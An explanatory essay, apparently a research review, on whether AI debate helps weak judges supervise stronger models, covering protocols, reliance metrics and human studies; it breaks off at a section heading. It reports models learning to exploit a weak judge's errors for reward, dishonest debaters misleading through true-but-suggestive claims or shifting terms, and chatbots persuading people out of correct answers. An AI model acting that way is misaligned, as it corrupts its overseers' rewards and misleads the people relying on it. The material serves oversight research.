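# Does debate reduce a judge's reliance on AI claims it cannot verify?

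## The judge, the advisor and the claim that cannot be checked

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, science questions, mathematics and computer code, and have proved theorems about idealised versions of it. Most of them hope that having an opponent will mean the judge doesn't have to trust a capable system's claims without checking them.

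In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program that an AI model wrote for a contest problem called "Construct a tree". A tree here is a set of points (nodes) branching out from a single root, and a node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it. The program has to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total s, or recognise that no such tree exists. The model's program ruled a request out only when s was smaller than n, so it let through some impossible requests. The root's subtree always has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes adds at least 1, so the total can never be less than 2n − 1. For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program would let through a request for 3.

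A weaker model had to accept or reject this program. Without a critic, it traced the problem's sample inputs, added one trivial case, tabulated its checks and accepted the program. In a second run, another copy of the stronger model read the program first and objected, giving the lower bound and an input on which the program fails. The weaker model derived the bound itself, traced the case of three nodes and a total of 3, and rejected the program.

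The judge here is the weaker model, but it could also be a person, such as a reviewer who reads code but has never studied trees. An advisor is any AI system that gives the judge answers or arguments, so the model that wrote the program and the model that attacked it are both advisors. "This program is correct" was an unverifiable claim for this judge because the judge could not establish it with the evidence, knowledge, skill and time it had. Once somebody had put forward the claim that "Three nodes cannot give a total of 3", the same judge could check it in a few lines. Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends on the judge, and a specialist in graph algorithms might have caught the error unaided.

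### Supervising a more capable system

The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding good behaviour in AI systems when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. The usual strategy is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed, and must take far less effort than redoing the work.

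A judge's reliance on claims it cannot verify is awkward to study, because nobody can grade the judge's answers without knowing the correct ones. Researchers therefore choose questions with known answers and make sure the judge lacks something the advisors have. What the judge lacks varies considerably between experiments.

A verdict can settle a decision, such as whether a reviewer merges a program or sends it back, or it can serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare or score a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that would score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound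 truthful.

The judge in such training may itself be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. When there was no critic, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its answers became less accurate. It had learned to exploit the judge's errors, a behaviour researchers call judge hacking.

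Errors that are tolerable in decisions can be serious in rewards. If a reviewer mistakenly passes one bad program, the harm is limited to that program. But if the reviewer passes every program that comes with a tidy table of checks, training will teach the model to supply the tables. The direction of the error matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward the model had earned.

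### Three protocols

**The judge alone.** In the simplest arrangement, the judge hears no arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had the judge read a question and pick between two answers, one of them right. When the question was about an article, they tested the judge both without the article, as a floor, and with it, as something like a ceiling. Elasky and colleagues also used a different baseline, in which the judge reads the problem and an advisor's finished answer, hears no defence of it, and marks it correct or incorrect. Comparing results with either baseline shows whether listening to advisors helps the judge.

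In **consultancy**, a single advisor, the consultant, argues for one answer. In the form that Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge sees a question and two answers, and the consultant must defend one chosen at random, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge and consultant take turns. The judge can ask questions and ends the session when it has heard enough.

Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which a knowledgeable adviser may be dishonest and the listener cannot tell. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one model gives an answer and a person who could not have produced it asks follow-up questions. But an ordinary chatbot is not wrong half the time. In "open" consultancy the consultant defends whichever answer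 it believes, and in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues the consultant's own choice was right on 88% of the questions that came with an article and 84% of the text questions that did not. Kenton and colleagues concede that the coin toss probably makes ordinary consultancy a weak baseline. Readers therefore learn little from a finding that debate beats consultancy unless they know which kind of consultancy was tested.

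**Debate.** Two advisors argue and the judge decides between them. Michael and colleagues ran most of their debates with people standing in for the AI debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and their procedure is a good one to follow in detail:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states how likely each seems. The experimenters have given each debater one of the answers at random.
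2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, then the first debater replies, then the second, and so on round by round. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be certified quotations from the source text. (A consultant gets double, so that the judge reads as much per round.)
4. After each round the judge states its probabilities again and either continues or stops.

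The judge scores log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability it finally assigns to the correct answer and t is the number of times it chose to continue. The logarithm rewards the judge for reporting what it really believes, and the second term penalizes each extra round. A judge that assigns 80% to the correct answer breaks even on one more round if that round raises the probability to about 83%. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

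Most later experiments with AI debaters use a simpler format. The judge reads a finished transcript, often of three rounds, and gives a verdict without asking questions. The debaters may speak simultaneously or in turn. They reason privately before speaking, and the judge sees only the speeches.

In a further variant, the advisors are not assigned answers. One advisor produces its own answer and a critic responds to it, as in the tree case. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the two compete directly, so if the first earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree or disagree, and both advisors can win or both can lose. Because both may be wrong together, the judge can no longer assume that one of them is right, as it can when it knows that one debater has been assigned the correct answer.

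### Why the judge cannot check

A judge may be unable to check a claim because the judge cannot see the evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the questions were about science-fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters long. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only what they chose to quote. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge was of almost no help. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* uses an even simpler setup, in which only the debaters can read page-long descriptions of fictional continents. The same problem occurs outside experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. According to the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, for about a month outsiders could not read the 1,147-page written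 proof, so even experts among them could not have checked it.

A judge may also see everything but lack the knowledge or skill to assess it. The five physicists whom OpenAI convened had the Yang–Mills proof. They checked that its machine-readable version matched the problem, but they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put ordinary people in a milder version of this position. Participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters knew more than the participants but had no secret document to draw on.

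The remaining obstacle is time. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 in the form of some 17 million lines of code, which, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, is more than any person could digest. Office work has a humbler version. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and more and more of the human reviews consisted of approval without comment. A reviewer there could presumably have checked any one of those changes properly, just not all of them. (The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the thinner reviewing did no damage that the company's records show.)

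Mathematics has an unusual way out of the time problem. Lean, the language of Alpöge's code, comes with a small program that checks every logical step, and the organisation that develops Lean ran it and declared full confidence in the proof. Readers can then rely on the checker instead of on Alpöge or the model that helped him. But someone still has to confirm that the checked code proves the claim made in words. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics, a Cambridge team found that the code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. The code probably does solve the problem, but a reader who trusted the paper because the code had passed was assuming that the two matched. Most claims that people put to AI systems have no such checker.

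These obstacles overlap, since a layman with enough time and a good library could gain some expertise, but an opponent can help with each in a different way. If the judge cannot see the evidence, the opponent can quote the passage that the first advisor left out, and the judge need only read it. If time is short, the opponent can point to the one line worth checking. If the judge lacks the skill, the opponent can offer an explanation, but the judge has to assess it with the same limited skill. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage on the story questions weakens once the judge can see the story, which suggests that some of the benefit came from supplying evidence rather than from better checking. That kind of benefit is weak evidence that debate would help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

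### Whom the judge believes

In the tree case, the judge changed its verdict after the critic spoke. It might have worked through the counterexample and seen the program fail, in which case it would have reached the same verdict if the counterexample had come in an anonymous note. Or it might have found the critic more convincing than the author, in which case a confident "this is wrong" with no counterexample might have worked just as well. Elasky and colleagues report that the judge worked through the counterexample, but they had to read the transcript to find this out because either process could have led to the same verdict.

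In another of their transcripts, the opposite happened. A program gave correct results for every n ≥ 1 but failed at n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge made a table showing the program handling n = 0 as a special case, although the code had no such case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. It had treated the objection as testimony to reconcile with the rest, when it could have settled the question by checking the code.

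People can also respond to how a case is argued more than to its substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 participants judge debates over who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or excessive length, while the story stayed the same. Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the effect in debates not selected this way. Having an opponent in every debate did not cancel the effect.

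A judge relies on its advisors' claims to the extent that its verdict depends on who asserted what. Adding a second advisor for a debate might reduce this reliance, or it might only change which advisor the judge believes. Counting correct verdicts is not enough to distinguish the two, because a judge who always sides with the more credible advisor will often be right if credible advisors tend to be right. Deferring to someone who knows better is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when verdicts are also used as rewards. Training then pushes both advisors to become more credible to this judge by whatever means work, and a judge who has only credibility to go on cannot notice when credible advisors no longer tend to be right.

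## What reliance means and how it is measured

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts an AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. If the two answers already match, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the advice had any effect. To measure how much a judge's verdict depends on an advisor, they therefore need cases in which the judge would otherwise have answered differently.

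This definition also counts judges who switch because they checked an argument themselves, like the judge in the tree case. Researchers can allow for this by also offering the answer without reasons, since a judge who accepts it then is relying only on the advisor's word.

### Trust, accuracy, agreement and calibration

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that help distinguish reliance from several things that resemble it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot before answering again. The experimenters told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's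 own answer and was right in about half the cases.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose chatbot had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose chatbot had been right half the time and 61% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong. The 61% is high partly because each student's fifth question was one they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

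Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The students whose chatbot had misled them four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they distrust.

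Accuracy can change little even when reliance is high. Across all three groups, 79% of the students adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation, yet the share of correct answers fell only from 51% to 47%. The chatbot had persuaded some students to correct their mistakes, but it had also persuaded others to give up correct answers.

Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because a judge and an AI that know the same things will agree without either following the other. Agreement may also make people careless. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they already like its conclusion.

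Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often claims are true, so claims rated at 70% are true 70% of the time. A judge who knows that an advisor is right nine times in ten, and assigns 90% to every claim it makes, is perfectly calibrated without knowing which claims are wrong.

### Justified and blind reliance

Reliance is justified when the judge has good evidence that the advisor is usually right, and blind when the judge would follow the advisor whether or not that were true. Both can produce the same verdicts, so the only way to tell them apart is to vary how often the advisor is right and see whether the judge's behaviour changes.

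In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues stopped showing students the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer on the final question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When students were shown the correct answers to earlier questions, the chatbot persuaded 67% of them if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. When they were not, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

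Outside experiments, people often go without feedback, as some of the students did. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct and that financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turns out. Reliance also seems to start high rather than build up. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had a track record.

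Even justified reliance offers little protection against a particular false claim. When chatbots with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer in the first experiment, they persuaded the student 96% of the time, though there were only 24 such conversations. The students' reliance was reasonable, because they had seen the chatbot get four hard questions right and had no way to tell that its next answer was wrong.

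The opposite failure, under-reliance, means not following advice that deserves to be followed. Many studies count each rejection of right advice as under-reliance and each acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues object that this judges people with hindsight. Someone who follows an advisor that is right 90% of the time will occasionally accept a wrong answer, but may still be making the best use of the available information. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the advice with how often an ideal decision-maker would follow it given the same information. A lower rate is under-reliance and a higher one is over-reliance. A person can also do worse than the ideal by following the advice about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

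### Discrimination

Discrimination is how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones:

J = P(accept, given that the advice is right) − P(accept, given that the advice is wrong)

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It equals 1 for a judge who accepts all correct advice and no incorrect advice, and 0 for one who accepts both at the same rate.

How J relates to accuracy depends on how often the advisor is right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, and the advisor is right with probability q. A judge who accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b answers correctly with probability qa + (1 − q)(1 − b). If the judge accepts 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, and the advisor is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. With an advisor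 who is right 90% of the time, the same judge's accuracy rises to 74% without any change in the judge's behavior.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | J | Accuracy if advisor is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if advisor is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 90% |

With the better advisor, the judge whose J is 0.4 does worse than a judge who accepts everything. It rejects 24 of 100 pieces of advice, and 18 of the rejected pieces are correct. It can spot some errors, but not well enough to justify overruling such a good advisor so often. For a single decision, accepting everything may therefore be the sensible policy.

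The calculation changes if verdicts are used to train the advisor, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Right answers then earn a on average and wrong answers earn b, so being right adds a − b, which is J. A judge who accepts everything can be 90% accurate, yet rewards right and wrong answers equally. If wrong answers are easier to produce, training may lower the advisor's accuracy, and this judge's accuracy will fall by the same amount.

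### The consultant who is wrong half the time

When the advisor is right half the time, accuracy reduces to (1 + J)/2. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports consultancy accuracy this way, as the unweighted average of judges' accuracy with right consultants and with wrong ones. Judges in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues were 74% accurate, which corresponds to a J of about 0.48 under this formula.

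So the coin toss makes accuracy a measure of how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, but it also removes the benefit of having an advisor that is usually right. Debate has no such loss, because one debater always argues for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, say that the usual comparison of the two amounts to finding that people do better when they always hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong side.

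Michael and colleagues used the coin toss to simulate a dishonest advisor and also to make the two answers equally likely before anyone speaks, as they are in debate, so that neither protocol starts with an advantage. The baseline is a reasonable test of whether a judge can catch a bad advisor, but it is a poor estimate of how often people who consult ordinary chatbots end up with the right answer, because those chatbots are usually right.

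Making the consultant more realistic does not necessarily improve supervision. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own side, it was usually right, but the judges were equally convinced when it was wrong. Such judges score well but have a J close to zero, as in the first row of the table with a 90% advisor.

A further problem with comparing debate to a lone consultant is that debate adds both a case for the other answer and replies between the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Any gain from debate over double consultancy is therefore due to refutation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline tried in the 2024 paper.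 It also describes an experiment in which stronger consultants won more agreement while judges became less accurate. If a consultant is wrong half the time, this can happen only if judges' acceptance of wrong answers rises by more than their acceptance of right ones.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate. Few protocols with a weak judge could beat that accuracy, even though the judge in OpenTrust doesn't supervise the AI at all.

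Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an advisor earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after hearing an advisor argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing an advisor argue for it. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes a truthful advisor with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. The measure is similar to J, but it uses degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and a logarithmic scale.

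When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The agent score difference then increases with the judge's belief in the right answer. The objection to judge accuracy is therefore weak for these debates, and matters mainly when researchers compare them with consultancy or with a judge working alone.

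Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and stronger models as advisors, some of which had a calculator. Debate did best, while consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone or read a single argument without asking questions. The researchers suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, but the experiment was small and used only one judge model.

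A logarithmic difference can also mislead, because a judge who gives probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same score as one who gives 0.8 and 0.4, although the first hardly believes anyone. The experiment used a squared-error score, which also avoids infinite values. More seriously, the method depends on models arguing for falsehoods on request about as well as a model that had learned to deceive would argue for them unprompted.

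### Beliefs corrected and beliefs lost

Studies of people who receive AI advice usually record their answers before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. Some report how often people switched to the AI's answer. Others report how far people shifted towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls weight of advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

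Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with a more useful pair of ratios, for which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong.

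On two-option questions, the ratios add up to 1 + J, where J is calculated only from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed.

These ratios are less useful for debate experiments in which the judge starts out knowing nothing. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so the judge had hardly any initial belief to correct or lose.

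Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this kind of analysis to ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgments about deepfake videos. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated the procedure's results by combining judgments people had already made without AI. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

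When the AI disagreed with people who received its advice, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a J of 0.14. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a J of 0.18. The tie-breakers were only slightly better at telling right from wrong. Most of their gain came from siding with the AI far more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. On these averages, always siding with the AI in a disagreement would have been correct about as often as the tie-breakers were, roughly 62% of the time, compared with 52% for people who received advice.

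J shrinks towards zero for anyone who accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, however good they are at spotting errors. Berger and colleagues therefore also use signal detection theory, which estimates the ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from the general willingness to accept it. Applying their formula to the averages gives 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, again a small gap. Having the AI explain its answers did not consistently improve this ability either.

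Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a chatbot disagreed with the participant and its track record could not show whether it was right in that conversation. The chatbot persuaded 81% of participants when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a J of 0.10. Participants followed it in about three-quarters of disagreements, compared with less than a third in the datasets of Berger and colleagues, but the two groups were about equally poor at telling when the AI was right.

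Conversation accounts for part of the difference in reliance. In the third experiment, 17% of students who saw only a message giving the supposed correct answer abandoned a confident correct belief for the wrong one, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, and Jones and colleagues caution that this may have made them easier to persuade.

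Participants' limited ability to tell the AI's true claims from its false ones depended on what they already believed. Being right gave the AI an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their original answer, the group that most needed help judging its claims, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

### When people follow too little

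*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people were too sceptical of AI when fact-checking, whereas the experiments with chatbots could suggest that people are mainly not sceptical enough. In 2024, 1,501 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated against the known answers, and a link to a Google search. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and told them that the estimates were calibrated.

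Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI, but they weren't just copying it. When the AI gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, they were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it gave a probability below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better by following it.

In a second round, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work between people and an AI. People were right 68.9% of the time without AI help and 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimates. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimates. It was 74.7% when people decided the rest without the estimates, so almost all of the gain came from having the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

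Agarwal and colleagues attribute nearly all of the under-response to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants had marked as certainly false, 29% were true. The attribution is less secure than the accuracy figures because it rests on a model of how people combine evidence and on an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Participants also put in less effort when they had the AI's estimates. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was uncertain.

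Wolczynski and colleagues cite several studies in which self-described experts rejected good advice while novices accepted bad advice. But Jones and colleagues found that people's self-rated knowledge of a field did not predict whether they resisted the chatbot, although their confidence in the particular answer did.

When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As an advisor improves, more of its answers are right, so wrongly rejecting them reduces overall accuracy more. A critic who merely made participants like these more suspicious would probably have reduced both their reliance and their accuracy.

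## The argument that an opponent can do the judge's checking

To be useful, a critic has to make the judge doubt false claims more than true ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, argued that an opponent can do this even for a judge who knows much less than the debaters, because in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called this their central claim, and said that whether it holds in a given setting is a matter for experiment. The reasoning behind it has five premises:

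1. A false answer rests on at least one false step.
2. The opponent can find a false step.
3. The opponent gains by exposing it.
4. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a claim that the judge can check.
5. The judge decides that claim correctly.

If all five hold, a debater defending a false answer loses to a competent opponent, and developers who train models to win debates are also training them to tell the truth. The judge has to check only the claim on which the dispute ends, not the whole answer.

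### Adding up a million numbers

Suppose a company's accounts contain 1,048,576 entries, all whole numbers, and the judge has time to look up just one. One debater, Alice, states the total. The other, Bob, says it is wrong. They then repeat four steps:

1. Alice splits the disputed list in half and states a subtotal for each half.
2. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the figure Alice is defending.
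3. Bob picks the half whose subtotal he says is wrong.
4. That half becomes the disputed list.

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a single entry remains after 20 splits. The judge looks it up. Alice wins if it has the value she gave, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose the true total is 5,000,000 and Alice claims 5,000,007. Her first two subtotals must add up to 5,000,007, so at least one is wrong. She can put the whole error of 7 in one half, or 3 in one and 4 in the other, but she can't get rid of it. Bob has added up the list himself, so he can always pick a half that contains an error. By the end, Alice has committed to a false value for one entry, perhaps 19 where the accounts have 12. If her total had been right and her subtotals honest, Bob would have had nothing false to pick.

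The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one number. Alice has stated 40 subtotals, and Bob disputed 20 of them. The other 20 cover the remaining 1,048,575 entries, and the judge has compared none of those subtotals with the accounts.

The lookup is informative because Bob picked the entry. If the judge had picked it at random, the lookup would be almost useless, since it would miss a single false entry about 999,999 times in a million. But if Alice's total were false, Bob could have followed the error down to a false entry and won, so if Alice wins, the judge can conclude that her total is right. If Bob wins, the judge learns only that Alice said something false. The undisputed subtotals may be false too, so the judge shouldn't treat them as facts.

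The judge therefore now relies on Bob's ability and motivation to catch Alice instead of on Alice's word. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments at OpenAI, similarly told Filan (2021) that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the other debater raised the criticisms that mattered.

Irving and colleagues give another example, in which each debater can see a photograph and may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he concedes the point, so the judge can accept many claims about pixels without seeing any of the pixels.

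Alice must also be unable to change her story. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. Between them, they revealed six pixels to a third program, which acted as judge. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance. That fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the experiment is weak evidence about arguments in words.

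"AI safety via debate" gives an example in ordinary language, a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare climates, prices and beaches, but the debate follows only the line of objections that the debaters consider decisive. If Alice switches to Hawaii she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali and then, after the passport objection, of Alaska.

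### What a limited judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues support their argument with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computing problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this program can solve the problems called P. With one advisor to propose solutions, it can settle the problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as with a large sudoku.

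Adding an opponent expands the set of problems the judge can decide. Alice now has to make a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob, and each extra round adds another reply and counter-reply. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, but no faster than a fixed power of that length, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains far more than NP.

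One such problem is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Go, when the game has a limit on turns. A judge working alone would have to consider a vast number of continuations. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

The halving procedure also works for counting the prime numbers below 2²⁰⁰. Alice states a count, and the debaters split the range 200 times. The judge does 200 additions and checks whether one number is prime, which a program can do quickly. But the debaters need to know the counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for any existing computer.

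Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, showed that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In their procedure, Alice writes out every elementary step of a calculation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation of 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads only 23 bits (zeros or ones): 20 to identify the step, one for its result and two for the values that went into it.

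These results depend on debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and on a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present theirs only as an analogy. Their result establishes that a judge can settle a debate about a problem it cannot solve. It gives no reason to think that real debaters can find each other's errors, or that people can check claims as reliably as a program.

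### Misleading answers with no false step

An argument in words can mislead even when every step is true, unlike a total, which can be false only if one of its parts is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters could make a series of true claims that suggested a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that the honest debater could dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

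Dishonest debaters could also use a vague term early and decide what it meant once they knew which part of the argument was under dispute. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the model when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy hasn't been given the later part of the debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit it. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that without such questioning, a term's meaning could change from one claim to the next, and a judge who saw only the last claim might not notice.

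An opponent's checking is also harder when the question involves chance. Suppose Alice must give a typical outcome of a weather simulation with random variation. She could choose the variation so that every hour looks plausible but the week ends in a storm that almost no real run would produce. Bob might expose this by finding some measurement that drifts implausibly, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measurement always exists.

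A correct answer can also contain a false step. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. An error in the working did not settle that, but it made the working unreliable, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In the accounts example, Alice loses if the final entry is false, even if her errors cancel out and her total is right. This rule makes the judge's task easy, but it means that the judge sometimes rejects a correct answer because it was badly defended.

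### The opponent's incentive

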